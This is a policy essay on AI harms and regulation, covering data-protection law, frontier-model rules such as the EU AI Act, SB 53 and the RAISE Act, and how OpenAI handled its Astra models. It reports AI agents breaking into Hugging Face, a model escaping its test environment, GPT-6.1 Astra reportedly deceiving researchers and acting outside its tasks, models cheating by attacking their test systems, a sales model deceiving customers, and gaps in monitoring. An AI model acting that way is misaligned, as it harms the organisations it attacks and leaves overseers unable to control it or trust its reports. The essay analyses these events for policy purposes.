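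Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge, and under the new policy it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The change closely matches the argument that a developer loses little by pausing when it has a long lead, but without one would lose the market to a rival that might be less careful.

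That argument is reasonable, but every developer can make it, including the least careful one, and it is convenient for a company that wants to keep going. The change shows that competition can weaken a voluntary commitment even at a company that advertises its caution, but not that the weaker commitment has harmed anyone.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for the AI industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general call and promised to match the commitment on evaluators.

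The essay is consistent with the February decision, although the essay looks cautious and the decision looks incautious. A company that pauses alone loses its place in the market, but it can keep that place if an agreement binds its rivals too. A sceptic could reply that leading companies also benefit when nobody can overtake them, so an agreement to slow down might protect their profits. That would be a reason to let governments set the terms, but the underlying problem would still be real. Hartzog drew the same lesson from facial recognition, where Google's restraint did not stop Clearview.

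There is little evidence that commercial competition has already caused harm. To find out whether it rushed the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators would need to know what managers said about deadlines, and the technical reports don't cover that.

### Incentives acting through capability

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses social media to present the case for blaming incentives. If outrage increases attention, it argues, a feed algorithm learns to supply outrage, and the fault lies in the algorithm's objective, not its intelligence. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) similarly traces emotional harms from chatbots to training that rewards engagement and agreement over accuracy or long-term wellbeing.

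Both are right about the objective, but the harm also depends on how well a system pursues it. A crude chatbot with the same objective would flatter people clumsily and lose their interest. Shapira and colleagues note that sycophancy tends to increase as models get larger. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model had to be good enough at reading people to find the 2% of users who were vulnerable to manipulation.

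In a laboratory test, a commercial incentive also caused harm through a model's skill at selling and deceiving. *The Missing Red Line* (2026) describes instructing models to sell products and maximise profit. One prompt told Google's Gemini 3 Pro that its sole objective was revenue per interaction and that nobody measured customer satisfaction. The model deceived a customer about toxic cleaning products, added unauthorised charges and signed the customer up for a hidden subscription. Few companies would write such a blunt instruction, so the test is weak evidence of how often this happens in shops.

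Incentives usually act through capability rather than compete with it as an explanation. They help determine which capabilities a company builds, what it trains its systems to do and how long it tests them, and the resulting product then causes the harm. An analyst who gave incentives their own percentage beside data and capability would count much of the same harm twice, because incentives are already behind part of the harm from the other two. The order of causes is clearer here than in the phone-company scam, since the reward generally comes before the design.

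Incentives can cause harm without an advanced system, however. The Australian government used simple arithmetic to seek savings through Robodebt, and a shop can set prices by postcode with a simple rule. In those cases the incentive leads to harm through data and careless deployment.

Removing the commercial motive would not remove all of the harm. Sycophancy comes partly from raters who prefer to hear that they are right, and a charity that trained a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings would face the same bias, though it would have less to lose by correcting it. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a model endorses a user's false belief, which would need a reliable way to detect such agreement. They haven't tested whether their version keeps the model as useful. The penalty might also make a company's product less popular.

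## Policies aimed at data and business models

Data laws restrict what companies may collect about people and what they may do with it. They can reduce harm by leaving thieves less to steal and by making tracking less profitable. How much they help depends on how strict they are and whether the harm requires personal data.

### Limits on collection and purpose

The best-known data law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a contract, to use personal data. It must state a specific purpose, collect only what that purpose requires, and delete data it no longer needs. Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

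The GDPR would let the phone company in the scam hold addresses and bank details, because it needs them to send bills. But the company would have to delete most records of customers who left years ago, and it couldn't pass the file to an advertising partner without a legal ground. A thief would then find a smaller file and fewer copies of it. The fraud against current customers could still go ahead.

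Many US state laws also require data minimisation, but they let the company choose the purpose. If a law limits collection to the purposes a company discloses, the developer of a torch app can collect users' locations and sell them after adding a line to its privacy policy. Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which took effect in October 2025, ties collection to the product or service the customer asked for, so the developer would have to show that the app needs location data to work as a torch. Maryland also bans the sale of sensitive data, such as health information and precise location, even if the customer agrees. The law seems too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

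### Orders to delete a model

A company that has built a profitable model from data it shouldn't have had may treat a fine as the price of the data. The FTC has therefore sometimes ordered companies to delete the model as well as the data.

In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, whose Ever app stored people's photographs. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition by default for most users, used their pictures to develop software that it sold to other businesses, and kept the pictures of people who had closed their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the pictures and every model it had developed with them. A year later the FTC applied the same remedy to WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected data from children without their parents' permission.

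These orders should discourage other companies, since a developer that obtains or uses data improperly risks losing the product. But the FTC first has to find deception, unfairness or a breach of a specific law, and by then the company may have replaced the model. Everalbum, which had renamed itself Paravision, said its latest model already did not use photographs from Ever.

A leading general-purpose model would be a much harder target because it is very expensive to build, millions of people may depend on it, and nobody can easily remove one person's data from its weights. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in December 2024 that a regulator could order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model. No regulator seems to have given such an order to a leading developer.

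### Limits on targeted advertising

If a company can't use a profile to choose advertisements, it has less reason to build the profile. The EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting children with advertisements based on profiling, and from using sensitive data such as religion or health to target anyone. Maryland bans targeted advertising to under-18s. Most US state privacy laws instead let adults opt out, so tracking continues for everyone who does nothing.

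Rules about profiles may also miss newer kinds of advertising, such as the ads in ChatGPT, which can rely on the current conversation alone. OpenAI's limits on those ads are voluntary.

### Apple's tracking prompt and financial fraud

The best evidence that restricting tracking reduces harm comes from a change Apple made voluntarily. On 26 April 2021 it began requiring every iPhone app to get the user's permission before reading the phone's advertising identifier, a code that lets companies link what someone does in different apps. The prompt is the same for every company, and an app can't ask again after a refusal. By March 2022 only 17% of iPhone users had agreed.

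Bian, Pagel and colleagues (2023), in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*, tested whether Apple's change reduced fraud. They reasoned that to impersonate someone, fraudsters need recent data, such as a live password or current address, and need to link records from different sources. Apple's change made both harder, but only for iPhone users, so they compared US zip codes with many iPhone users to those with more Android users. They estimated each area's share of iPhones from the phones that visited its shops, and counted complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, from January 2019 to June 2022.

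After the change, a zip code with an iPhone share 10 percentage points higher had 6.1% fewer complaints than it would otherwise have had. Areas with higher and lower iPhone shares had followed similar trends before April 2021, then diverged within about two months. Complaints that depend on stolen details, such as identity theft, fell most, while complaints about mortgages and student loans barely changed. Prices for stolen financial data and data from phones rose on dark web markets, which suggests that less was on sale.

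Bian and colleagues also looked for the opposite effect after the US Congress repealed rules in 2017 that would have made broadband providers get consent before sharing browsing histories. Complaints rose in areas whose providers collected more kinds of data. This supports the main finding, but the rules had never taken effect, so providers' behaviour may have changed less than the repeal suggests.

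The size of the effect is uncertain. iPhone owners tend to be richer and better educated, and adjusting for differences in age, income, education and unemployment shrank the estimated effect by up to half. Complaints also don't prove fraud. In a much broader FTC collection, which includes many complaints unrelated to stolen data, the fall was only 1.1%. The study is a working paper and has not been peer reviewed.

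The researchers used the 1.1% figure to estimate the money saved. Americans reported $6 billion of fraud losses in 2021, and about half of their smartphones were iPhones. The calculation is 0.011 × (50/10) × 0.83 × $6 billion, or about $274 million a year, where 0.83 is the share of users who refused tracking. The 0.83 probably shouldn't be included, because the 1.1% already reflects how many people refused. Without it, the estimate is $330 million a year.

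A bigger problem is that fraudsters may have switched to Android users. In that case, fraud would have risen in areas with few iPhones, and the gap between areas would overstate how much fraud the change prevented. The higher prices on the dark web are some evidence that total supply fell, but they aren't conclusive.

The data behind the main results end five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so most of these fraudsters worked without a language model. In the scam table, removing the records prevents 10 units of harm without a language model and 80 with one. If real fraud works like that, the same restriction on tracking would prevent more harm today. Bian and colleagues found a larger effect when they extended their data to the end of 2024, but their figures for iPhone share were out of date by then, and much else had changed.

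### What the GDPR changed

Researchers have mostly measured the GDPR's effects on companies' data and markets rather than on harm. Mert Demirer and colleagues compared European and American customers of a large cloud-computing provider and found that the European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their data processing by 15%. Storing less data leaves less for thieves to steal, though the study doesn't show whether firms deleted sensitive records or only useless ones.

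The GDPR had a weaker effect on tracking. Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz studied a company that tracked visitors to travel websites. After the GDPR, it saw 12.5% fewer consumers, but it could follow the remaining ones for longer, and they were worth more to advertisers. Many of those who opted out had probably been deleting their cookies, the small files that sites use to recognise visitors, so each had looked like a series of new people and their data had been less useful.

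The GDPR also seems to have helped the largest firms at first. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg examined more than 27,000 websites and found that a week after the law took effect, sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. They tended to keep the big ones, particularly Google and Facebook, so concentration in that market rose by 17%. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted among advertising suppliers. App developers suffered more. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that the GDPR drove about a third of the apps from Google's store and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps were surely of little value, but others might have competed with the large firms on privacy.

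### Competition law

Competition regulators try to give people more choice. A dominant company can impose bad terms because its users have no good alternative. If a regulator stops it from shutting out rivals, some rivals may offer better terms, and the company may have to match them.

Germany's competition authority applied this reasoning to data in 2019, when it ruled that Facebook had abused its dominance by combining users' data from WhatsApp, Instagram and other websites without their voluntary consent. The EU's Digital Markets Act now places a similar restriction on the largest platforms. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta €200 million under that law for making people choose between accepting combined tracking and paying for a subscription.

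Structural remedies, such as forced sales, are rarer. In November 2025 a US judge rejected the FTC's attempt to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp. In the Google search case, another judge found that Google had kept its monopoly illegally, but in September 2025 he declined to make it sell its Chrome browser. He instead banned exclusive distribution deals, including those for its Gemini chatbot, and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

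That order shows how competition and privacy can conflict, since sharing people's search records helps rivals but gives more companies a copy to protect. In 2025, France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million over the same tracking prompt that seems to have reduced fraud. The authority accepted Apple's aim but found that the prompt burdened other companies' apps excessively. There is little evidence yet that any of these remedies has reduced harm from AI, and competition between companies that all sell advertising could increase tracking.

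### Why consent and individual rights fall short

The law treats personal data mainly as a matter between one person and one company. Salomé Viljoen, a law professor, argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that this approach leaves out most of the people affected. Companies value a person's data largely because it reveals things about other people who share their characteristics.

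Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 of an insurer's customers agree to tracking. The insurer learns from their data that 20% of people with a certain age, job and postcode later claim for back trouble, compared with 5% of everyone else. A woman in that group who has always refused tracking then asks for a quote. She has to give her age, job and postcode, and the insurer charges her more because of what it learned from the tracked customers. Her refusal didn't protect her, and the customers who agreed didn't know their data would affect her.

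Viljoen doubts that paying people for their data, or giving each of them more control over it, would solve the problem. She wants public institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate, on behalf of everyone those uses affect. She doesn't think collecting less data is always better, because data about groups can also help a city to run its water supply or a health service to plan.

In *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, a 2025 essay for an Oxford blog, Ignacio Cofone describes an inference economy. Uber can use a passenger's phone battery level to estimate prices, and life insurers use data from fitness trackers. People can agree to share their location or heart rate, but they can't meaningfully agree to inferences they can't predict. Cofone adds that AI systems now make decisions about loans, job applications and bail, and that a person's earlier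 consent has little influence over those decisions.

His remedy is liability for harm. A driver who obeys the speed limit can still be liable for negligence, but a company that follows its privacy policy and completes the required paperwork often escapes responsibility. Liability would give companies a reason to think about harms that no rule covers. Liability is less promising where victims can't tell who harmed them, and the fraud study suggests this is common. About half of the CFPB complaints were about the three credit bureaus, often because a victim first saw the damage on a credit report and couldn't trace the firm that had lost the data.

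The success of Apple's prompt is a reason not to give up on consent altogether. It avoided two familiar weaknesses, because companies couldn't design the question themselves and people who ignored it were protected by default. It also dealt with a harm that suits individual choice. A thief needs someone's own details to impersonate them, so people who refuse protect themselves. The prompt would not have helped the woman with the expensive insurance quote.

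Cofone would probably object to judging privacy rules by fraud alone. He thinks it is a fallacy to value privacy only when its loss leads to harms like identity theft, because manipulating people through their data also damages their dignity and autonomy. On that view, the $274 million is only part of the benefit.

### The EU's plan to ease AI training

The EU is now considering looser rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position. Article 88bis of that text would explicitly let companies rely on "legitimate interest" to use personal data in developing and running AI.

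Legitimate interest is already one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for processing personal data. A company relying on it must identify a concrete interest, show that it needs the data, and weigh its interest against people's rights. According to TecnoAndroid's *GDPR, l’UE apre al legittimo interesse per addestrare l’AI*, the European Data Protection Board accepted in its December 2024 opinion that AI developers could sometimes use this ground, after a case-by-case assessment.

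Sources disagree about what the Council's text would change. noyb, a privacy campaign group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, says it would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, and calls this "digital expropriation". TecnoAndroid reports that under the text, building or running an AI system is not in itself a legitimate interest, and a company would still have to explain why it needs the data and what alternatives it considered. If so, noyb overstates the change. But the company would make that assessment itself, and a regulator that disagreed might find out only after the company had trained the model.

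The Council's version also weakens the Commission's proposed unconditional right to object by referring to the ordinary GDPR right, under which people generally have to give reasons based on their own situation. People who have never used an AI company's products may not know that it has their data, so they are unlikely to object in time.

Another change concerns pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces a name. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the definition of personal data but add an article under which the same records may be personal for one organisation and not for another that has no realistic means of identifying anyone. This follows a ruling of the EU's highest court. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports noyb's fear that tracking codes and internet addresses would regularly fall outside the law. The line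 is difficult to draw because AI agents in one identification experiment named most of the people for a few dollars each, and a company that cannot realistically identify people this year may be able to next year without collecting anything new.

The text would also require companies to report a breach to regulators only if it was likely to create a high risk to people, and would give them 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The Council removed the part of the package most similar to Apple's prompt, a proposal to let people set their cookie preferences once in their browser. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) concludes that the Council mostly wants to make data easier to use, often in ways that reduce privacy.

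The Council did add safeguards elsewhere, to an exception for using sensitive data in AI, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. There is a good case for some such exceptions, because an employer can't easily check whether its hiring software disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing applicants' ethnicity. According to Caroli's *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026), a separate AI law, which legislators agreed in May 2026, already allows developers and users of any AI system to process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

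None of the Council's changes to the GDPR is law yet. The European Parliament had not adopted a position by late October. In its *Data Privacy Ranking*, the campaigning website GDPR-OMNIBUS counted more than 1,000 amendments filed by members of the Parliament. A draft report by two parliamentary committees largely kept the GDPR's protections for individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). National leaders called in March for agreement on simplification before the end of 2026, according to a Council of the EU document. The GDPR changes now look unlikely to meet that deadline, and any agreement could be challenged in court.

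### The US federal privacy bill

The United States has no general federal privacy law, though 22 states have their own. Bipartisan bills stalled in Congress in 2022 and 2024, partly over whether a federal law should override stronger state laws and whether individuals could sue. In April 2026 House Republicans introduced the SECURE Data Act, which they had drafted without Democrats.

The House Republicans' federal privacy bill would let people see, correct and delete their data and opt out of targeted advertising. Companies would need consent to use sensitive data, and parental consent for data about teenagers under 16. Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* explains that regulators would have to give a company at least 45 days to correct a violation before acting, and that individuals could not sue.

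Null (2026) points out in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises* that the SECURE Data Act's data minimisation rule would only make companies limit data to the purposes they disclose, which existing law already requires. The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects, probably including Maryland's stricter rule. Mondaq's *The SECURE Data Act* warns that it might also affect Illinois's law on face scans and other biometric data. Supporters have a point that 22 different laws are a burden, especially for small businesses, but a national standard could have copied Maryland's.

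The bill would improve on current law by covering broadband providers, the companies in the fraud study's 2017 test. But it would exempt financial institutions subject to an older federal privacy law. Bian and colleagues found significant falls in data breaches and other cyber incidents at financial firms with popular phone apps after Apple's change, so the bill would leave out one of the places where limits on tracking seem to have helped most.

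At a House subcommittee hearing on the privacy bill in June 2026, the committee's chairman said that America was competing with China to innovate, not with Europe to regulate (IANS, *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data*, 2026). The bill does not appear to have advanced since. In November, Democrats won majorities in both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when new members take office in January 2027, and Democrats are unlikely to revive one that overrides state laws and bars private lawsuits. A Democratic bill would need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto, so the states will probably continue to make most American privacy law.

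### Harms that data rules don't reach

If a data law left the fraudster in the scam with no stolen records, 20 of the 100 units of harm in the scam table would remain. The same law might not prevent any of the harm from an attack on a computer network, because someone can ask a model to find a flaw in a company's server and write a program to exploit it without using anybody's personal data.

Data laws also largely fail to cover agents that exceed their instructions, because they mostly regulate what organisations decide to do with people's information. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody had decided to use Hugging Face's data. The GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data secure, so a European regulator could act if an agent exposed customers' records, but not if it damaged a system that held no personal data.

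Data minimisation can limit what an agent can reach. A restaurant-booking agent that sees only a calendar and one payment card can't leak its user's messages. But it can still book the wrong restaurant, or make too many bookings, with the access it needs to do its job.

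## Policies aimed at model capability

Lawmakers have written a separate set of rules for harms that don't depend on personal data, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's servers. These rules target the most capable general-purpose models and put duties on the companies that train them.

Policies aimed at model capability mostly follow the same sequence, and developers do most of the work. A threshold determines which models and developers a rule covers. The developer tests each covered model for dangerous skills, adds safeguards if it finds such skills, and publishes or files an account of what it did. It must also report serious incidents, and under a few rules an outsider checks its claims.

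### Counting computing power

Most laws set the threshold by the number of operations, such as additions and multiplications, that a developer uses to train a model. The EU sets it at 10^25, and California and New York set it at 10^26. A developer with 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach the EU threshold in about 12 days and the California and New York threshold in about 116.

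A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, but can't test the model's capabilities until it exists. A compute threshold also spares small companies. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that training a model at the EU threshold costs tens of millions of euros, though it acknowledged that models below the threshold might also pose systemic risk.

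DeepSeek's base model shows how large that gap can be. It uses about 37 billion of its weights to process each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and calculating the weight updates takes about four more. The total is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. This is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one, yet the reasoning model DeepSeek built on this base in January 2025 competed with the best American models.

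Lawmakers have partly allowed for this. The European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the largest models, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt. New York counts the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Neither threshold counts the computing power a model uses to answer questions, which now accounts for some of the improvement in the best models.

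California and New York add a second threshold, annual revenue above $500 million, for their strictest duties. Revenue is a good guide to which companies can afford a safety department, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous their models are. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers would have lighter duties than OpenAI.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. High-impact capabilities are one ground for classifying a model as having "systemic risk", according to the current text of Article 51 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

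The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content, so the Act may also help novelists find out whether a developer used their books.

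In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent the requests and is assessing the replies.

The companies have a reasonable defence, because the Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules don't apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. A hacked server is not obviously a product on the market, and a court might find the Commission's reading too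 broad. The Commission's case would be easier to make for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face, if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission may also argue that OpenAI's risk assessment failed.

### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters and to have a way to shut their models down. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must also publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

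According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the attack on Hugging Face was the first big test of SB 53, and the law did not cover it. The law's definitions probably explain why. A developer must report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents injured nobody. A developer must report that a model deceived it only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that this outcome was a mistake. In August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

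The duty to follow a published framework may matter more than incident reporting. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had promised to publish risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has tested the claim. The law could also encourage vague frameworks, since a company that promises less has fewer commitments to violate.

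On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack under older laws on public nuisance and unfair business practices (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If he wins, ordinary liability law will have covered a case that the state's frontier law missed. Two days after he sued, California published recommendations for further legislation, including security standards and continuing oversight of developers (Varona, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*, 2026).

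New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report most incidents, or 24 in some cases, and requires them to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This second duty is useful because the Hugging Face attack began inside a developer. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has already opened a registration portal, and that on 17 November its attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law. A new centre at Binghamton University will help to review the companies' frameworks.

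Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, has similar requirements and adds independent audits of developers' compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The audits are probably the most important difference between the state laws, because an auditor might find a problem that the company has missed or would prefer not to report.

New York's fines are small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion would take in $1 million in about 26 minutes, while its largest possible EU fine would be $600 million. The threat of a public finding, or a lawsuit like Bonta's, may influence a large developer more than the New York fine.

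### The White House accord

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary measures. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor would then test the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board would oversee the auditor's reports.

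The accord mentions models that hack into systems in unintended ways, which SB 53 largely missed. But Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge and doesn't specify what an auditor must test. The companies will write the standard auditors apply, so the audits' value will depend on how good that standard is.

According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to set up their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to hold the first board review by then. The public can now at least notice if a company misses these dates, which the accord's original text did not allow.

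### How OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra

Of the rules discussed here, only companies' own frameworks set thresholds based on tested skills. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for hacking skills, High and the higher Critical. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

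On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra was at the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's reasoning for risky actions. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, its first model at that level.

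OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

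Irregular, the outside security company that tested Astra in September, also found it dangerous but reported no success against fully hardened targets. The two results don't necessarily conflict, since the targets and computing budgets may have differed. But the Critical rating depends on success against hardened targets, so independent testers have so far confirmed only part of the case for it.

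OpenAI released Astra that month but limited its advanced hacking skills, at first to a small group of testers. It warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). The monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI could have publicized the model as dangerous at less expense, which suggests that publicity was not its only motive.

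OpenAI has also paused training several times. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and it held back a larger reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments. It fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

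In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI gave a milder explanation, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

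OpenAI made a real sacrifice, since a competitor gained several weeks from the cancellation. But OpenAI chose the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the model was ready, and in August it began rewriting the framework. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause shows how easily a company can change such rules.

### What the rules detected and what they prevented

The events of 2026 are much better evidence that people can detect dangerous behaviour than that the rules prevent harm.

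| Event | Who found it | What OpenAI did | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Paused some training | METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour |
| Astra's hacking skills | OpenAI | Limited access | Irregular found a real risk, but no success against fully hardened targets |
| Escape during training | OpenAI | Paused training and blocked internet access | Apparently nothing |
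| GPT-6.1 Astra's conduct | OpenAI | Cancelled the release | Apparently nothing |
| Gaps in OpenAI's monitoring | METR and Redwood Research | Said it had fixed those affecting production safeguards | The gaps, but not the fixes |

None of these discoveries seems to have come from a law. The victim found the attack, OpenAI found the problems with its models in its own tests, and outsiders in a pilot review found the monitoring gaps, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. But developers send some reports to California in confidence, so SB 53 may have revealed problems that the public doesn't know about.

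The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest failure of prevention. OpenAI says its retrospective tests suggest that the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the attack. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but didn't use them when testing its most dangerous models. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that known methods of control would have been enough, though the evidence comes from OpenAI's own tests.

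OpenAI's evidence that Astra is safer also comes from its own tests. In one set of attempts to get round the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This improvement is substantial, but it is smaller against an attacker who keeps trying than the refusal rates suggest. If ten attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). At the older model's 41% chance per attempt, that rises to more than 99%. But real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and watches suspicious accounts across conversations.

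In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems, as the agents had done at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to cheat in 56% of tests, and Astra never tried. The post doesn't give the number of tests, which matters because even with no attempts in 100 tests, the true rate could be about 3%. At that rate, about 36 of 1,200 agents, the number that took part in July, would try to cheat. A good result for one version is also weak evidence about the next. GPT-6.1 Astra, the next model, did worse at the related skill of staying within its authority, which is partly why OpenAI cancelled it.

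Even an effective rule would be hard to recognise. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% a year and a law halves it. The chance of ten years without such an attack rises from about 82% to about 90%, so a decade without one would be very weak evidence that the law had worked. Researchers can learn more from near misses, such as escapes that developers contained, but only if developers report them. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity that it found by reviewing what its agents had done. It might have found fewer cases if nobody had discovered the first one.

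Restricting access to a model also gives defenders time, and the value of that time depends on how they use it. In the escape tests OpenAI ran before resuming training, its agents discovered that attackers could exploit a flaw in Brotli, a program that many websites use to compress data. The source code had contained a fix since February, but Brotli's developers did not release a new version until OpenAI told them. Without the tests, users would probably have stayed exposed until someone else, perhaps a criminal with an open-weight model, noticed the problem.

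### The objection that simple systems also do harm

The main objection to these laws, made by Hoffmann, is that a compute threshold misses simple systems that do harm. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that a law covering only the largest models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. In *California SB 53* (2025), which has a similar compute threshold, the California Legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need another law.

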